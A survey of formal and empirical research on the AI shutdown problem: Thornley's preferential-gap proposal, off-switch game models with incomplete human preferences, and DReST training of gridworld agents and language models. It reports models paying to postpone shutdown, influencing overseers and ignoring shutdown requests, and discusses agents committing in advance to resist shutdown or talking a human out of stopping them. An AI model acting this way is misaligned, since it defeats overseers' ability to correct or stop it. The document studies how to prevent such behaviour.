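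The derivation assumes that preferences between lotteries of any single length satisfy the usual axioms of expected utility, including completeness and transitivity. That gives the agent a utility scale for each length, but no way to compare the scales. The *Ramsey Yardstick* provides one. A dollar counts for as much in a short trajectory as in a long one if the agent is indifferent between these two lotteries:

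- an even chance of a short trajectory with $1 or a long one with nothing
- an even chance of a short trajectory with nothing or a long one with $1

To check that this is a tie and not a gap, developers would raise the $1 in the first lottery to $2 and see whether the agent always chose that lottery. By changing the scales, they can make the agent behave as if early shutdown had any fixed probability they like. The important thing for the agent is that its actions don't affect that probability.

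The last two conditions connect lotteries. *Indifference Between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries* resembles the condition with that name in the First Theorem, but here it applies to two lotteries with the same probabilities of each length. The agent is indifferent between them exactly when it remains indifferent after both are mixed in the same proportion with a third. In the investment example, the Yardstick makes this condition unnecessary, and the proof goes as follows:

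1. *Worsen the investment slightly.* Let M be an even chance of a short trajectory with nothing or a long one with $2.50. By Neutrality, the agent prefers investing to M.
2. *Move a dollar between lengths.* Let N be an even chance of a short trajectory with $1 or a long one with $1.50. By the Ramsey Yardstick, the agent is indifferent between M and N.
3. *Compare with taking the dollar.* Taking the dollar gives $1 at either length. By Neutrality, the agent prefers N.
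4. *Join the results.* By transitivity, the agent prefers investing to taking the dollar.

Thornley does not consider replacing transitivity in the last step with a weaker condition. In the example, Suzumura consistency would prevent the agent from weakly preferring the dollar, but the agent could still have a preferential gap between the two actions and choose the dollar half the time. Acyclicity would let it prefer the dollar, because the loop would contain a tie. The argument therefore needs transitivity to show that the agent is reliably useful, but at most acyclicity to show that it avoids costly resistance.

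Neutrality+ also makes the agent's preferences complete between lotteries that give positive probability to the same lengths. If a capable agent chooses only between such lotteries once deployed, it has no preferential gaps among its options. The gaps it has in training, between lotteries of different lengths, are meant to make it ignore the probability of shutdown later. So part of Thornley's answer to the worry that such an agent will complete its preferences is that they are already complete, in a harmless way, over the options it actually faces.

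Ignoring that probability can make the agent reckless. In another of Thornley's examples, honest work earns the user $1 and then almost certainly another $100, while theft earns $2 and then almost certainly leads to shutdown. Work has an expected value of $100 and theft $3, but theft earns a dollar more at each trajectory length, so a neutral agent steals. Thornley replies that people can shut the agent down and retrain it to value honesty. That would correct the recklessness, as long as the first offence is not a catastrophe.

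### The conflict with Independence

The usual theory of choice under uncertainty includes an axiom called Independence. An agent that prefers X to Y must also prefer X mixed with a third lottery Z to Y mixed with Z in the same proportion. Lederman (2023), in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, proves that Independence and Negative Dominance can conflict when preferences are incomplete. He imagines a consumer who wants more apples and more oranges but does not rank every trade of one for the other. She has a gap between her holdings and a trade that gives her four apples for two oranges, written (4, −2), and also between her holdings and the reverse trade, (−2, 4). She values a gamble on one kind of fruit at the average amount it yields.

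1. An even chance of gaining or losing four apples is as good as her present holdings, and so is an even chance of gaining or losing four oranges. By Independence, so is an equal chance of (4, 0), (−4, 0), (0, 4) or (0, −4).
2. Improve (−4, 0) to (−4, 4) and (0, −4) to (4, −4). By Independence, she prefers the new lottery to her present holdings.
3. Average the outcomes that differ in only one fruit. The pair (0, 4) and (−4, 4) becomes (−2, 4), while (4, 0) and (4, −4) becomes (4, −2).

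She therefore prefers an even chance of the two trades to her present holdings, though she doesn't prefer either trade to those holdings. This violates Negative Dominance. Lederman keeps Negative Dominance, gives up Independence, and constructs a consistent theory with this combination.

His proof does not carry over to POST, because it needs an agent that wants more of each good when the other is fixed, and a POST-agent does not want more length. Suppose an agent compares two lotteries only when they give each length the same probability, and then prefers the one with more expected facts. This agent satisfies POST, POSL, transitivity, Independence and Negative Dominance. But when an action changes the probability of shutdown, the agent has no preference, so it chooses at random between Allow and Resist.

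This agent violates ILPACS, the condition that Thornley's argument relies on mainly. An agent with a gap between two outcomes is not obviously committed to never giving something up to make one of them more likely, since the sacrifice would be worthwhile on some ways of filling the gap. Thornley argues that it would be strange to let a wheel choose between two flavours on Monday and bribe the seller to favour one of them on Tuesday. He also expects ordinary training to discourage such bribes. If a coffee-fetching agent doesn't care which of two identical cups it gets, paying the barista for one of them wastes its user's money. These are reasons to think that developers can train agents to satisfy ILPACS, but the condition does not follow from POST and transitivity.

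Accepting ILPACS means giving up Independence, as Thornley acknowledges with this example:

| Lottery | Short trajectory | Long trajectory |
|---|---|---|
| X | $1 (80%) | $6 (20%) |
| Y | $1 (20%) | $5 (80%) |
| Z | – | $1 (100%) |

A neutral agent prefers X to Y, because the two are equal in short trajectories and X is better in long ones. Suppose that a fair coin decides whether the agent gets Z instead. If it plans on X, its average payoff in long trajectories is (0.1 × 6 + 0.5 × 1)/0.6, or about $1.83. If it plans on Y, the average is (0.4 × 5 + 0.5 × 1)/0.9, or about $2.78. So the agent prefers to plan on Y before the toss, but if the toss leaves it with the choice between X and Y, it prefers X. Choosing Y means giving up a dollar in long trajectories to make early shutdown less likely, so the agent may want to commit in advance to resisting shutdown.

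Petersen's results do not remove this worry. The results for cases involving chance rely on comparing plans under every assignment of values that fits the agent's preferences, and Lederman notes that representations of this kind imply Independence. Under that assumption, a POST-agent would have a gap between Allow and Resist, because Allow ranks higher on some assignments and Resist on others.

Thornley replies that an agent must use resources to bind itself in advance or change its own preferences. If building a robot to resist shutdown on its behalf would take enough resources, Neutrality+ rules this out. A neutral agent also prefers the method that uses the fewest resources, even if that method makes immediate shutdown almost certain, so the operators would probably notice. If a method uses few resources and is also hard to detect, he expects the agent to commit itself to shutting down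 unless it gets the very best news. These replies depend on how many resources commitments take in practice, and a designer would want to keep that amount high.

### Stochastic dominance

The conflict between lotteries and their outcomes also appears in a simpler case. Suppose that a coin decides between these results:

| Gamble | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | s | l |
| Improved | l+ | s+ |

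Whichever way the coin lands, the agent has no preference between the two results. But the improved gamble offers the same chances of a short and a long trajectory, with better versions of both. Francis and Gustafsson (2025) argue in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* that a rational agent must prefer the improved gamble. They defend Stochastic Dominance, which requires an agent to prefer one gamble to another if, for every possible outcome, the first gamble is at least as likely to yield something at least as good as that outcome, and for some outcome it is more likely to.

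The rival view is that an agent need not prefer a gamble if it is certain not to prefer the result. One argument for it is that an agent may adopt the attitude it knows it would have with full information. Francis and Gustafsson answer with two gambles on a fair coin. One gives a better prize on heads and a worse prize on tails, and the other does the reverse. The agent should be indifferent between them before the toss, even though it knows it will not be indifferent afterward.

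Neutrality gives the same result as they do for the coin, since the improved gamble is better conditional on each length, but it also implies more than they do. If the agent can compare all trajectories of the same length, Stochastic Dominance ranks two lotteries only when each length has the same probability under both. Otherwise, one lottery is more likely to produce some length, and no trajectory of another length can make up for that. Stochastic Dominance therefore does not rank Allow against Resist, no matter how much the agent loses by resisting.

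Francis and Gustafsson reject Negative Dominance, which Thornley relies on. They describe a job with a salary of $160,000 and 35 days of vacation, and a gamble between $100,000 with 55 days and $200,000 with 5 days. The gamble averages $150,000 and 30 days, so someone who values both salary and vacation linearly would presumably take the job over the gamble, even without preferring it to either of the gamble's outcomes. In their view, Negative Dominance gives too much weight to overall rankings and neglects the considerations behind them.

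An agent could prefer one lottery to another exactly when they have the same expected length and the first has more expected facts. This agent satisfies POST and has transitive preferences. But it violates Negative Dominance, because it prefers a trajectory of length 2 with five facts to an even chance of lengths 1 and 3 with four facts each. It also violates Non-Arbitrariness, because it has preferences between some lotteries that share only some lengths, but not between those whose expected lengths differ. Thornley calls Negative Dominance a prerequisite for competent agency, yet this agent is not obviously incompetent.

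The objection weakens the case for Neutrality less than the case for POSL. Neutrality requires only that the agent have no preference between a lottery over trajectories of one length and a lottery over trajectories of another, and this can follow from POST and transitivity without Negative Dominance. Suppose that for every lottery over short trajectories there is a single short trajectory that the agent finds equally good, and likewise for long ones. For example, five facts for certain might be as good as an even chance of four or six. If the agent preferred a short lottery to a long one, then by transitivity it would prefer the matching short trajectory to the matching long one, which POST forbids. Developers could also train agents to satisfy POSL directly, since Thornley expects the method that produces POST to work for lotteries as well.

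## Choice functions in the off-switch game, 2025

Thornley's agent has preferential gaps. In another approach to shutdown, the agent tries to do whatever a particular person wants, and any gaps are in that person's preferences. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) introduced the basic model. A robot is considering an act but does not know how much the act is worth to the human it serves. It can do the act at once, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or propose the act and wait for her to either allow it or switch the robot off.

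Suppose the robot thinks that the act has an 80% chance of being worth 10 to the human and a 20% chance of being worth −20. Acting at once is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 on average. If the human knows the act's value and decides rationally, she will allow it only when it is worth 10, so waiting is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8 on average. With a rational human, waiting is never worse than the other moves, for the same reason that free information never hurts a decision-maker. It is strictly better whenever the robot thinks that the act might help and might harm.

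Soares and colleagues treated a button press as an event with some probability. In the off-switch game, a press is also evidence that the robot's proposed action is bad, which gives the robot a reason not to disable the switch. If the human pressed it at random, the value of waiting would be a weighted average of the values of acting and switching off, so it could not exceed the better of the two.

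Human mistakes weaken this reason. If she decides wrongly 10% of the time, waiting is worth 0.8 × 0.9 × 10 − 0.2 × 0.1 × 20 = 6.8, and it is better than acting as long as her error rate is below a third. But a robot that is certain the act is worth 10 expects only 9 from waiting, so it acts without waiting for her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think this is sometimes right, since a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not let the toddler switch it off.

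### A human described by her choices

Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game*, recast the problem as a game in which chance decides whether the human is rational. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, object that the irrational human in this version minimises her own utility and that the robot never learns what she prefers. In their version, the human first sends the robot a message listing some menus and what she would choose from each. The robot infers her utilities from these choices, compares the status quo with a new act, and then implements the new act, does nothing, or defers to her.

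The human is therefore a choice function, and the paper considers three rules that might generate it.

| Rule | She may choose an act if | Satisfies | Can violate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar optimisation | no other act has a higher utility | α, β, γ, path independence | – |
| Pareto dominance | no other act is better on every one of her utilities | α, γ, path independence | β |
| Union of best acts | it is best on at least one of her utilities | α, path independence | β, γ |

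Path independence requires that splitting up a menu not affect the final choice. Benavoli and colleagues regard it as a minimal requirement of rationality and note that all three rules satisfy it when there are finitely many acts. The other entries follow from the older theorems. A single utility ranks acts completely and transitively. Pareto dominance is a transitive strict preference, and the Pareto rule selects the acts that are maximal under it. Under the third rule, an act that is best on some utility remains best on it when other acts are removed, and removing acts that are best on no utility does not change which acts are best.

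The setting of this example comes from the later paper, but the numbers are invented. An employee of an online shop has to answer a customer who wants a refund for a defective product. The employee cares about revenue and the customer's satisfaction.

| Act | Revenue | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| Refund at once | 2 | 9 |
| Inspect the product first | 6 | 5 |
| Refuse | 4 | 1 |

Refusing is worse than inspecting for both satisfaction and revenue. Refunding is best for satisfaction and inspecting is best for revenue, so her choice set is {refund, inspect} under either of the last two rules.

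The two rules treat a partial refund, worth (4, 7), differently. Both let her choose it over a full refund, because it brings in more revenue, and over an inspection, because it pleases the customer more. When all three options are available, Pareto dominance still permits the partial refund, but the union rule does not, because the partial refund is best on neither utility. The union rule therefore violates γ. Choosing the greatest or maximal options under a preference relation always satisfies γ, so no preference relation can generate the union rule's choices in either way. α still guarantees that her choices from pairs are acyclic, but they no longer determine her choices from larger menus.

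### When the robot defers

For a human with a single utility, the February paper obtains these results:

| | Robot certain of her utility | Robot uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Rational human | Deferring ties with the best other move | Deferring is best |
| Fallible human | Deferring is never best | The answer depends on her errors and the robot's uncertainty |

If asking the human lowers the payoff at all, a robot that is certain of her utility is no longer indifferent and stops asking, even when she is rational. Benavoli and colleagues also simulated the game with 1,000 random utility functions and 30 noisy preferences from each. A robot that kept only its single best estimate of her utility never deferred, while robots that tracked their uncertainty sometimes did. They conclude that nobody should build such a robot on a model that makes only point predictions, as standard neural networks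 do.

With two utilities, the robot may have no best move. Suppose that the robot knows the numbers in the refund example, and that the human is rational and keeps the status quo unless the new act is better on both utilities.

| Status quo | New act | Implement | Do nothing | Defer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | Inspect | (6, 5) | (4, 1) | (6, 5) |
| Inspect | Refund | (2, 9) | (6, 5) | (6, 5) |

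In the first case, the robot should either carry out the inspection or defer, since she would accept it. In the second case, no move is better than another on both utilities, so the robot may defer but does not have to.

In December 2025, Benavoli and colleagues argued that the robot must be able to represent such gaps. If someone makes the employee choose between refunding and inspecting, she might weigh revenue against satisfaction, with a weight w on revenue that varies from one occasion to the next. Inspecting then scores 5 + w and refunding 9 − 7w, so she inspects when w is above 0.5 and refunds when it is below. Suppose that w averages 0.4 but exceeds 0.5 a fifth of the time. A robot that assumes complete preferences will treat her choices on those occasions as mistakes, although she is rational and merely undecided. At the average weight, refunding is worth 6.2 and inspecting 5.4.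 The robot therefore values deferring at 0.8 × 6.2 + 0.2 × 5.4 = 6.04, which is less than 6.2, and refunds without asking. Benavoli and colleagues made the same criticism of the data that developers use to align language models, because annotators usually have to pick one of two answers and cannot say that they find them incomparable.

### Two claims about deferring that fail

Both papers claim that the earlier results hold again if the human can have several utilities. In those results, no other move dominates deferring to a rational human, and if the robot is certain, some other move always dominates deferring to a fallible one. The February proof covers only pairs of acts that the human can compare. The December paper adds the assumption that she keeps the status quo when she can't compare two acts, but under that assumption neither claim holds in general.

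To see how the first fails, suppose the status quo is inspecting, worth (6, 5), and the new act is sending a voucher. The robot thinks the voucher is equally likely to be worth (9, 4) or (5, 8), and the employee knows which. She will keep inspecting in either case, because neither result beats (6, 5) on both utilities. Deferring is therefore worth (6, 5), while sending the voucher is worth (7, 6) on average, so a robot that compares averages will send it without asking.

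For each utility separately, the proof uses the fact that the average of the larger of two numbers is at least as large as either number's average. But deferring does not secure the larger number on each utility, because the human has to accept or reject the whole act. The problem remains with the normally distributed beliefs that the papers use. If the gains on the two utilities are independent, each with a mean and standard deviation of 1, implementing the act gains an average of 1 on each utility, while deferring gains about 0.91.

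The robot prefers the uncertain voucher to an inspection, though it prefers neither of the voucher's possible results to the inspection. This is the conflict Lederman found between averaging and Negative Dominance.

The second claim depends on the choice rule. Suppose the robot is certain of the employee's utilities but expects her to accept a refund by mistake one time in eight when the status quo is inspecting. Deferring is then worth (5.5, 5.5) on average. Neither (6, 5) nor (2, 9) is better than this on both utilities, so Pareto dominance permits deferring. The union rule forbids it, because deferring is not best on either utility.

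### Shutdown instructions above the task

The December paper extends the game to shutdown by pairing each act with a choice to shut down or keep running. The robot knows whether the human has told it to shut down. Benavoli and colleagues set three requirements:

- *D1.* If she has told it to shut down, it never blocks the shutdown.
- *D2.* If she has not, it never causes a shutdown.
- *D3.* Preferences about the task do not depend on preferences about shutdown, or the reverse.

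D3 implies that utility is the sum of two values, one for shutting down or running and one for the task. If the first value were fixed, D1 would require shutting down to be worth more than running, by more than any difference between tasks, and D2 would require the opposite. The first value must therefore depend on her instruction, in effect as a bonus for compliance.

A robot may not learn this bonus reliably from examples. If the examples leave out what the human had asked for, the robot learns to favour shutting down or running, whichever was more common. Benavoli and colleagues therefore recommend building the bonus in and learning only the value of tasks.

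They then argue that no finite bonus is large enough. If ignoring the instruction can gain 9 on each task, a bonus of 20 outweighs two tasks but not three. An infinite bonus would outweigh any number of tasks, but adding 3 or 5 to infinity makes no difference, so the robot could no longer rank tasks. Their solution is a lexicographic utility, under which the robot compares options by compliance first and considers the task only to break ties. Such preferences are non-Archimedean, so no number of gains on tasks can make up for a loss in compliance.

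### The gaps of the human and the gaps of the agent

Several utilities can also represent the preferences of Thornley's agent. Let the first utility be the number of facts, plus 100 if the trajectory is short, and the second be the number of facts, plus 100 if the trajectory is long. The utilities are then (105, 5) for s+, (104, 4) for s, (4, 104) for l and (5, 105) for l+. Pareto dominance yields the two strict preferences and four gaps of the running example, and the union rule gives the same choices.

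The gaps serve different purposes, however. The employee has not resolved how refunding compares with inspecting, and the robot has the same gap only because it adopts her utilities. If refunding brought in 7 instead of 2, the gap would close. Under POST, improving a trajectory never closes the gap between it and one of a different length, whatever people think of them. Thornley's agent can have paperclips as its only goal and still have no reason to prolong its run, whereas the robot defers because it shares the human's goals. Benavoli and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees can also fail if the robot and the human have different beliefs about the world.

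### Whether safety requires all three

The December paper concludes that uncertainty, incomplete preferences and non-Archimedean utilities are all necessary, given its assumptions of utilitarianism, expected utility maximisation and Bayesian reasoning. The argument for uncertainty works for a robot whose only aim is to maximise the expected utility of a fallible human with a single utility function. But the lexicographic robot complies with a shutdown instruction even if it is certain about everything, because it ranks compliance above its other aims.

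The robot in the paper's own solution to the shutdown problem does not need incomplete preferences, because a lexicographic order over a single task utility is complete. In the assistance game, a robot that treats the human's indecision as error bypasses the human if it is certain, but may still defer if it is uncertain. Allowing for incompleteness is worthwhile because it describes the human more accurately, but the paper does not show that oversight is impossible without it.

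The case for non-Archimedean utilities is even weaker, because the paper itself proves that a large enough finite bonus gives the same preferences as the lexicographic utility. The bonus also doesn't need to grow with the number of tasks. If the robot replaces the total task value t with t/(1 + |t|), which lies between −1 and 1 and keeps totals in the same order, a bonus of 2 is always enough.

Under uncertainty, strict priority does matter, but it could make the robot useless. A robot that ranks options first by their chance of compliance will give up any amount of work to raise that chance slightly. Benavoli and colleagues warn that a rule against killing might, in the same way, stop a robot from ever driving a car. They think a shutdown instruction is easier to handle because it is clear and people can prepare for its effects, as a pilot can take over from an autopilot. But even a clear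 instruction leaves some chance of a malfunction, and an agent that assigns every outcome some probability, as Thornley expects a capable agent to do, would rarely find two options exactly tied on their chance of compliance.

The model also leaves out part of the shutdown problem, because the robot acts only after the human has given her instruction. Suppose the robot can influence her beforehand, and expects its task to be worth 9 if she lets it run and 4 if she tells it to stop. It will comply either way, so the two futures tie on the first level and the task decides between them. A robot that ranks them this way has a reason to talk her out of telling it to stop. D2 does not prevent this, because it only stops the robot from shutting down unasked. Benavoli and colleagues leave time out of their model and acknowledge that an agent might accept a loss now to manipulate the button later.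 An agent that satisfied POST would have no preference between the two futures if they differed in length.

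## Tests of trained agents for gaps and cycles, 2024 to 2026

The case for POST depends on developers being able to train an agent to lack preferences between trajectories of different lengths. Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, tried this with very simple agents. They used random choice as the sign of a missing preference, so an agent counts as having a preference only if it always chooses the same way.

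Wentworth and Lorell's pizza pair showed a different sign of lacking a preference, since the pair keeps what it has unless both members prefer the alternative. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) argue against defining a lack of preference this way because in some choices the agent has nothing to keep. They prefer to define it by random choice, mainly because randomness is linked to ILPACS, the condition that an agent without a preference between two lotteries won't give anything up to make one of them more likely.

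### A reward for varying the length

The studies train agents in gridworlds, small grids in which an agent moves one cell at a time and collects coins. In an example from Cullen and colleagues, the agent shuts down after two timesteps, which is long enough to reach a coin worth 2. If it first enters a cell containing a shutdown-delay button, it gets a third timestep and can reach a coin worth 4.

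An agent rewarded only for coins learns to press the button every time. Thornley and colleagues therefore designed a reward called Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories (DReST). The agent plays the same gridworld many times in a row, and in run i it receives this reward for a coin of value c:

λ^(N − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

Here λ is a constant between 0 and 1, N is the number of earlier runs in which the agent chose the same trajectory length, k is the number of lengths available, and m is the most it could have collected at the length it chose. The fraction c/m makes the best coin at each length worth 1, apart from a small discount for time. The first factor rewards the agent for varying its trajectory length. If λ is 0.9 and the agent has chosen the short trajectory twice, a third short run earns 0.9 and a long run earns 1.11.

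The formula gives these totals over 32 runs, the number Cullen and colleagues used, for an agent that always takes the best coin:

| How the agent chooses a length | Expected total reward |
|---|---|
| Always the same length | 15.9 |
| At random, 70% to 30% | 30.6 |
| At random, 50% to 50% | 32.7 |
| Strict alternation | 32.9 |

Alternating between lengths earns the most reward, but it is predictable and requires memory. The method works only if the agent cannot observe or remember its choices in earlier runs. Thornley and colleagues prove that, under this restriction, any policy that maximises expected reward chooses every length equally often and collects as much as possible at each.

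They measure these two results separately. Neutrality is the entropy of the agent's choice of length, where Pr(l) is the probability that it chooses length l:

Neutrality = −Σ Pr(l) log₂ Pr(l)

With two lengths, this is 1 if the agent chooses each half the time and 0 if it always chooses the same one. Usefulness is the expected fraction of the available coins that the agent collects, given the length it has chosen:

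Usefulness = Σ Pr(l) × (average coins collected at length l) / (most coins possible at length l)

Three possible agents in the example gridworld would score as follows:

| Agent | Neutrality | Usefulness | Average coins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presses the button half the time, always takes the best coin | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Always presses the button, always takes the best coin | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Presses it 80% of the time, misses half the coins in short runs | 0.72 | 0.9 | 3.4 |

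The third agent collects more coins than the first but scores lower on both measures. The measures allow this by design, because if Usefulness counted average coins, only an agent that preferred the longer trajectory could get the maximum score.

### From one gridworld to many

In the main gridworld of the first study, the agent has four timesteps to collect coins worth 1, 2 and 3, and pressing a button adds four more. Thornley and colleagues trained ten agents with DReST and ten with a reward for coins alone. The DReST agents averaged 0.99 on Neutrality and 0.90 on Usefulness, compared with 0.20 and 0.94 for the coin-only agents, and learned to collect coins about as quickly as they did.

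Dividing by m requires developers to know how much an agent could achieve at each length, which they won't know for complicated tasks. Thornley and colleagues therefore trained new agents without the division, in a gridworld with one coin worth 1 and another worth anything from 0.01 to 100. Neutrality stayed above 0.5 as long as neither coin was worth more than ten times the other. A score of 0.5 is a loose standard, because an agent that chooses one length 89% of the time reaches it. Thornley and colleagues reply that even a lopsided choice is enough for their argument, since an agent that chooses at random with unequal odds would still be wasting resources if it spent them on making the odds more unequal.

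These agents stored a separate set of probabilities for each situation and faced the same gridworld in testing as in training. To see whether the behaviour would carry over to new gridworlds, Cullen and colleagues trained neural networks on 976 gridworlds with two standard reinforcement-learning algorithms, PPO and A2C, and tested them on 200 others. Many of these were rotations or reflections of one another, but no test gridworld was a variant of a training one.

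| Algorithm and reward | Usefulness in training | Usefulness in testing | Neutrality in testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, coins only | 0.947 | 0.667 | 0.000 |
| PPO, DReST | 0.886 | 0.742 | 0.747 |
| A2C, coins only | 0.911 | 0.635 | 0.000 |
| A2C, DReST | 0.921 | 0.742 | 0.769 |

The DReST agents were more useful than the others in new gridworlds, which surprised Cullen and colleagues. They suspect that choosing at random kept the agents from memorising the training set. Less varied training also lowered test scores. After 20 million timesteps, PPO agents trained on only the 34 original designs, without rotations or other variants, scored 0.51 for Usefulness and 0.52 for Neutrality, compared with 0.74 and 0.81 for agents trained on the full set.

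They then fine-tuned a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, on 400 written descriptions of gridworlds with five possible courses of action. In 1,000 new descriptions with more valuable coins, the model chose the best long trajectory 436 times and the best short one the other 564 times. A copy trained only to collect coins chose the best long trajectory every time.

A later version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* tests larger models (Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct) on prompts that describe ordinary work. In one prompt, the model has to write a policy memo and choose one of four options: a score of 7 or 6 on the shorter trajectory, or 10 or 8 on the longer one. On 500 prompts about kinds of tasks absent from training, fine-tuning reduced Qwen's average probability of choosing a long trajectory from 0.995 to 0.487, and Llama's from 0.789 to 0.502. Both models almost never chose the worse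 result at either length.

### Paying to postpone shutdown

The key question for shutdown is whether agents trained to choose randomly between definite lengths also satisfy Neutrality in Thornley's original sense, a condition on lotteries that forbids paying to change the chances of each length. Cullen and colleagues first tested this with 100 prompts that let Llama-3.2-3B influence a human overseer to postpone shutdown, at a cost in coins. The model trained only on coins influenced the overseer 91% of the time, and the DReST model 47%. The DReST model's rate is much lower, but it is also about what one would expect from a model that had merely learned to choose at random.

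The later version contains a better test, which also uses 500 prompts. In one prompt, a model drafting a speech can either spend time changing its chances of being shut down or leave them unchanged.

| Choice | If it shuts down early | If it shuts down later | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the chances alone | 4 (probability 60%) | 9 (40%) | 6.0 |
| Make early shutdown less likely | 3 (30%) | 8 (70%) | 6.5 |

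Interfering would lose the model a point at either length, so Neutrality requires it to leave the chances alone, but a model that maximises its expected score will interfere. DReST training lowered Qwen's average probability of interfering from 0.62 to 0.30, and Llama's from 0.42 to 0.23. Choosing at random would have raised Llama's probability towards 0.5, so these models learned more than random choice. Before training, interfering was the most likely answer on 59% of prompts for Qwen and 53% for Llama. Afterwards, it was the most likely answer on fewer than 1% for either model.

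The models still do not satisfy Neutrality, which requires an agent to choose the better lottery every time. If Qwen's answers were sampled at these probabilities, it would interfere in about three out of ten cases. By the studies' definition, it has no preference between interfering and leaving the chances alone. A system that always gave its most likely answer would do much better.

Cullen and colleagues also ran controls in which interfering carried no penalty, or improved the score at both lengths. Qwen became nearly indifferent when there was no penalty and favoured interfering when it raised both scores, as Neutrality predicts. Llama remained reluctant in both cases. It may have learned a simpler rule against changing the shutdown probabilities. Operators might welcome such a rule, but it is not evidence of neutral preferences.

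All these prompts state the lengths, probabilities and scores and require a single answer. In real work, a model has to infer that an action affects when it shuts down. Biyani and colleagues inserted shutdown requests into recorded work sessions and found that small changes in the setting could greatly affect compliance. In one set of command-line tasks, Qwen 3.8 27B failed to comply with 11.7% of requests when it could check that they were genuine, and with 47.5% when it could not. Their method measures compliance, which cannot establish that a model's preferences are incomplete, because an agent with complete preferences could also comply every time.

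### What random choice shows

Bradley's problem was that a person who takes a banana does not reveal whether she might also have taken the apple. If an agent chooses at random, an observer can find every option it may choose by offering it the same menu often enough. With the 8B models, Cullen and colleagues read the probability of each answer directly. They still need a cut-off to decide which options count as ones the model may choose, because a language model gives some small probability even to options it rejects.

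But choosing at random between s and l does not show that the agent has a gap, because it could instead be indifferent or have complete preferences that vary from one occasion to the next, as in the random utility model, a standard tool in microeconomics. *Stochastic Dynamics of Generative AI* (2026), which applies the model to networks of language models, describes it as giving each option a fixed utility plus a random disturbance, with the agent choosing the option with the highest total.

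Thornley and colleagues use the sweetening test to distinguish a gap from indifference. In one gridworld, DReST agents always chose a long trajectory with a coin worth 2 over a long one with a coin worth 1, and chose at random between the better long trajectory and a short one with a coin worth 1. In another gridworld, DReST agents chose at random between the short trajectory and the worse long one. A single agent that did all this would have a gap if its indifference was transitive. However, Thornley and colleagues acknowledge that they trained a separate agent for each gridworld, so no single agent showed the whole pattern.

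The coin prompts for Llama-3.2-3B come closer, although Cullen and colleagues do not analyse them this way. One model answered all the prompts, which had varying coin values. It passes the sweetening test if it chooses at random between a short trajectory with 30 coins and a long one with 35, and between the same short trajectory and a long one with 45, but always takes 45 over 35 when both trajectories are long. The model probably behaves this way, because it scored 0.97 on Neutrality across prompts with many such combinations and never took the lower coin value in a long trajectory. Someone could check by matching up its answers.

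The same answers make one kind of random utility unlikely. If each option's utility had its own small random disturbance, a model that never chooses 45 coins over 46 when the lengths are equal should not be undecided between 30 and 55 when the lengths differ. But a disturbance shared by all the long trajectories would explain the pattern. On each occasion the model would then have a complete ranking that strongly favoured one length, and it would pay to postpone shutdown whenever it favoured the longer one. It would therefore interfere about half the time, close to the 47% in the first overseer test. The rates of 30% and 23% in the later test count against this explanation but don't exclude it.

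Even a clear pass on the sweetening test would leave open the possibility of intransitive ties, which produce the same choices as gaps on every menu. Tests of the older conditions on choice functions need menus that share options:

| What to test | What the same agent must face | In these studies |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of preference between lengths | A short and a long trajectory | Yes |
| Gap or transitive tie | {s, l}, {s+, l} and {s, s+} | Separate agents, or implicit in larger menus |
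| α | A menu of three or more, and smaller menus taken from it | No |
| β | {s, l}, then the same menu with s+ or l+ added | Only the larger menu |
| γ | Two menus and their union | No |

Cullen and colleagues used menus of four and five options but never removed options from them. Llama's five options included a long trajectory with the higher coin (l+), a long one with the lower coin (l) and a short one with the lower coin (s). It chose l+ or s and rejected l. If it also chose at random when offered only s and l, it would violate β in the way that an agent with gaps should. Testing this would only require deleting three lines from each prompt.

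### Preference cycles in language models

Other researchers have looked for gaps and cycles in models not trained to have them. *Utility Engineering* (2025) tested language models of different sizes by having them compare possible states of the world. Larger models expressed their preferences with more confidence and answered more consistently when the wording changed, which the paper treats as a proxy for completeness. Their preferences also had fewer cycles (x ≻ y, y ≻ z and z ≻ x), and a utility function predicted their choices more accurately.

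Low confidence is a rough proxy for a preferential gap, because a tie or a confusing question can also cause it. Cycles are more informative, because a model with strict preferences that cycle over three options would violate α whichever option it chose from all three.

Whether a model's preferences are cyclic can depend on what counts as a strict preference. Suppose that a model answers each question by following one of three rankings at random: x above y above z, y above z above x, or z above x above y. It will choose x over y two times in three, y over z two times in three, and z over x two times in three. An observer who records the majority answer to each question will find a cycle, as can happen in majority voting, even though every ranking the model uses is transitive. Under Thornley and colleagues' definition, the model has no strict preferences and therefore no cycle.

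If the trend in *Utility Engineering* continues, ordinary training will move models towards complete preferences, and Thornley's theorems will then apply to them. Qwen's baseline behaviour is consistent with this, since it chose the long trajectory almost every time before DReST training. Developers who want preferential gaps between trajectories of different lengths will therefore probably have to create them deliberately, though they may need to do less to make preferences acyclic.

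### What neutrality costs

Thornley and colleagues say that the "shutdownability tax" is small, meaning that DReST agents need little extra training to collect coins well. Thorstad objects instead that the agents perform worse once trained. He compares a neutral agent to someone who decides not to pay his taxes because he would be richer that way whether or not he goes to jail for it. This person ignores how not paying affects his chance of going to jail. Similarly, a neutral agent does as well as it can at each trajectory length but ignores its ability to change the length.

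In Thorstad's gridworld, the agent has two timesteps, and pressing the button adds three. An ordinary agent presses it and collects both coins. A DReST agent does so only half the time, but both agents score 1 on Usefulness. Adding coins that only the longer trajectory can reach makes the difference in coins collected arbitrarily large. With two possible trajectory lengths, however, an agent that chooses each half the time always collects, on average, at least half as many coins as an ordinary agent.

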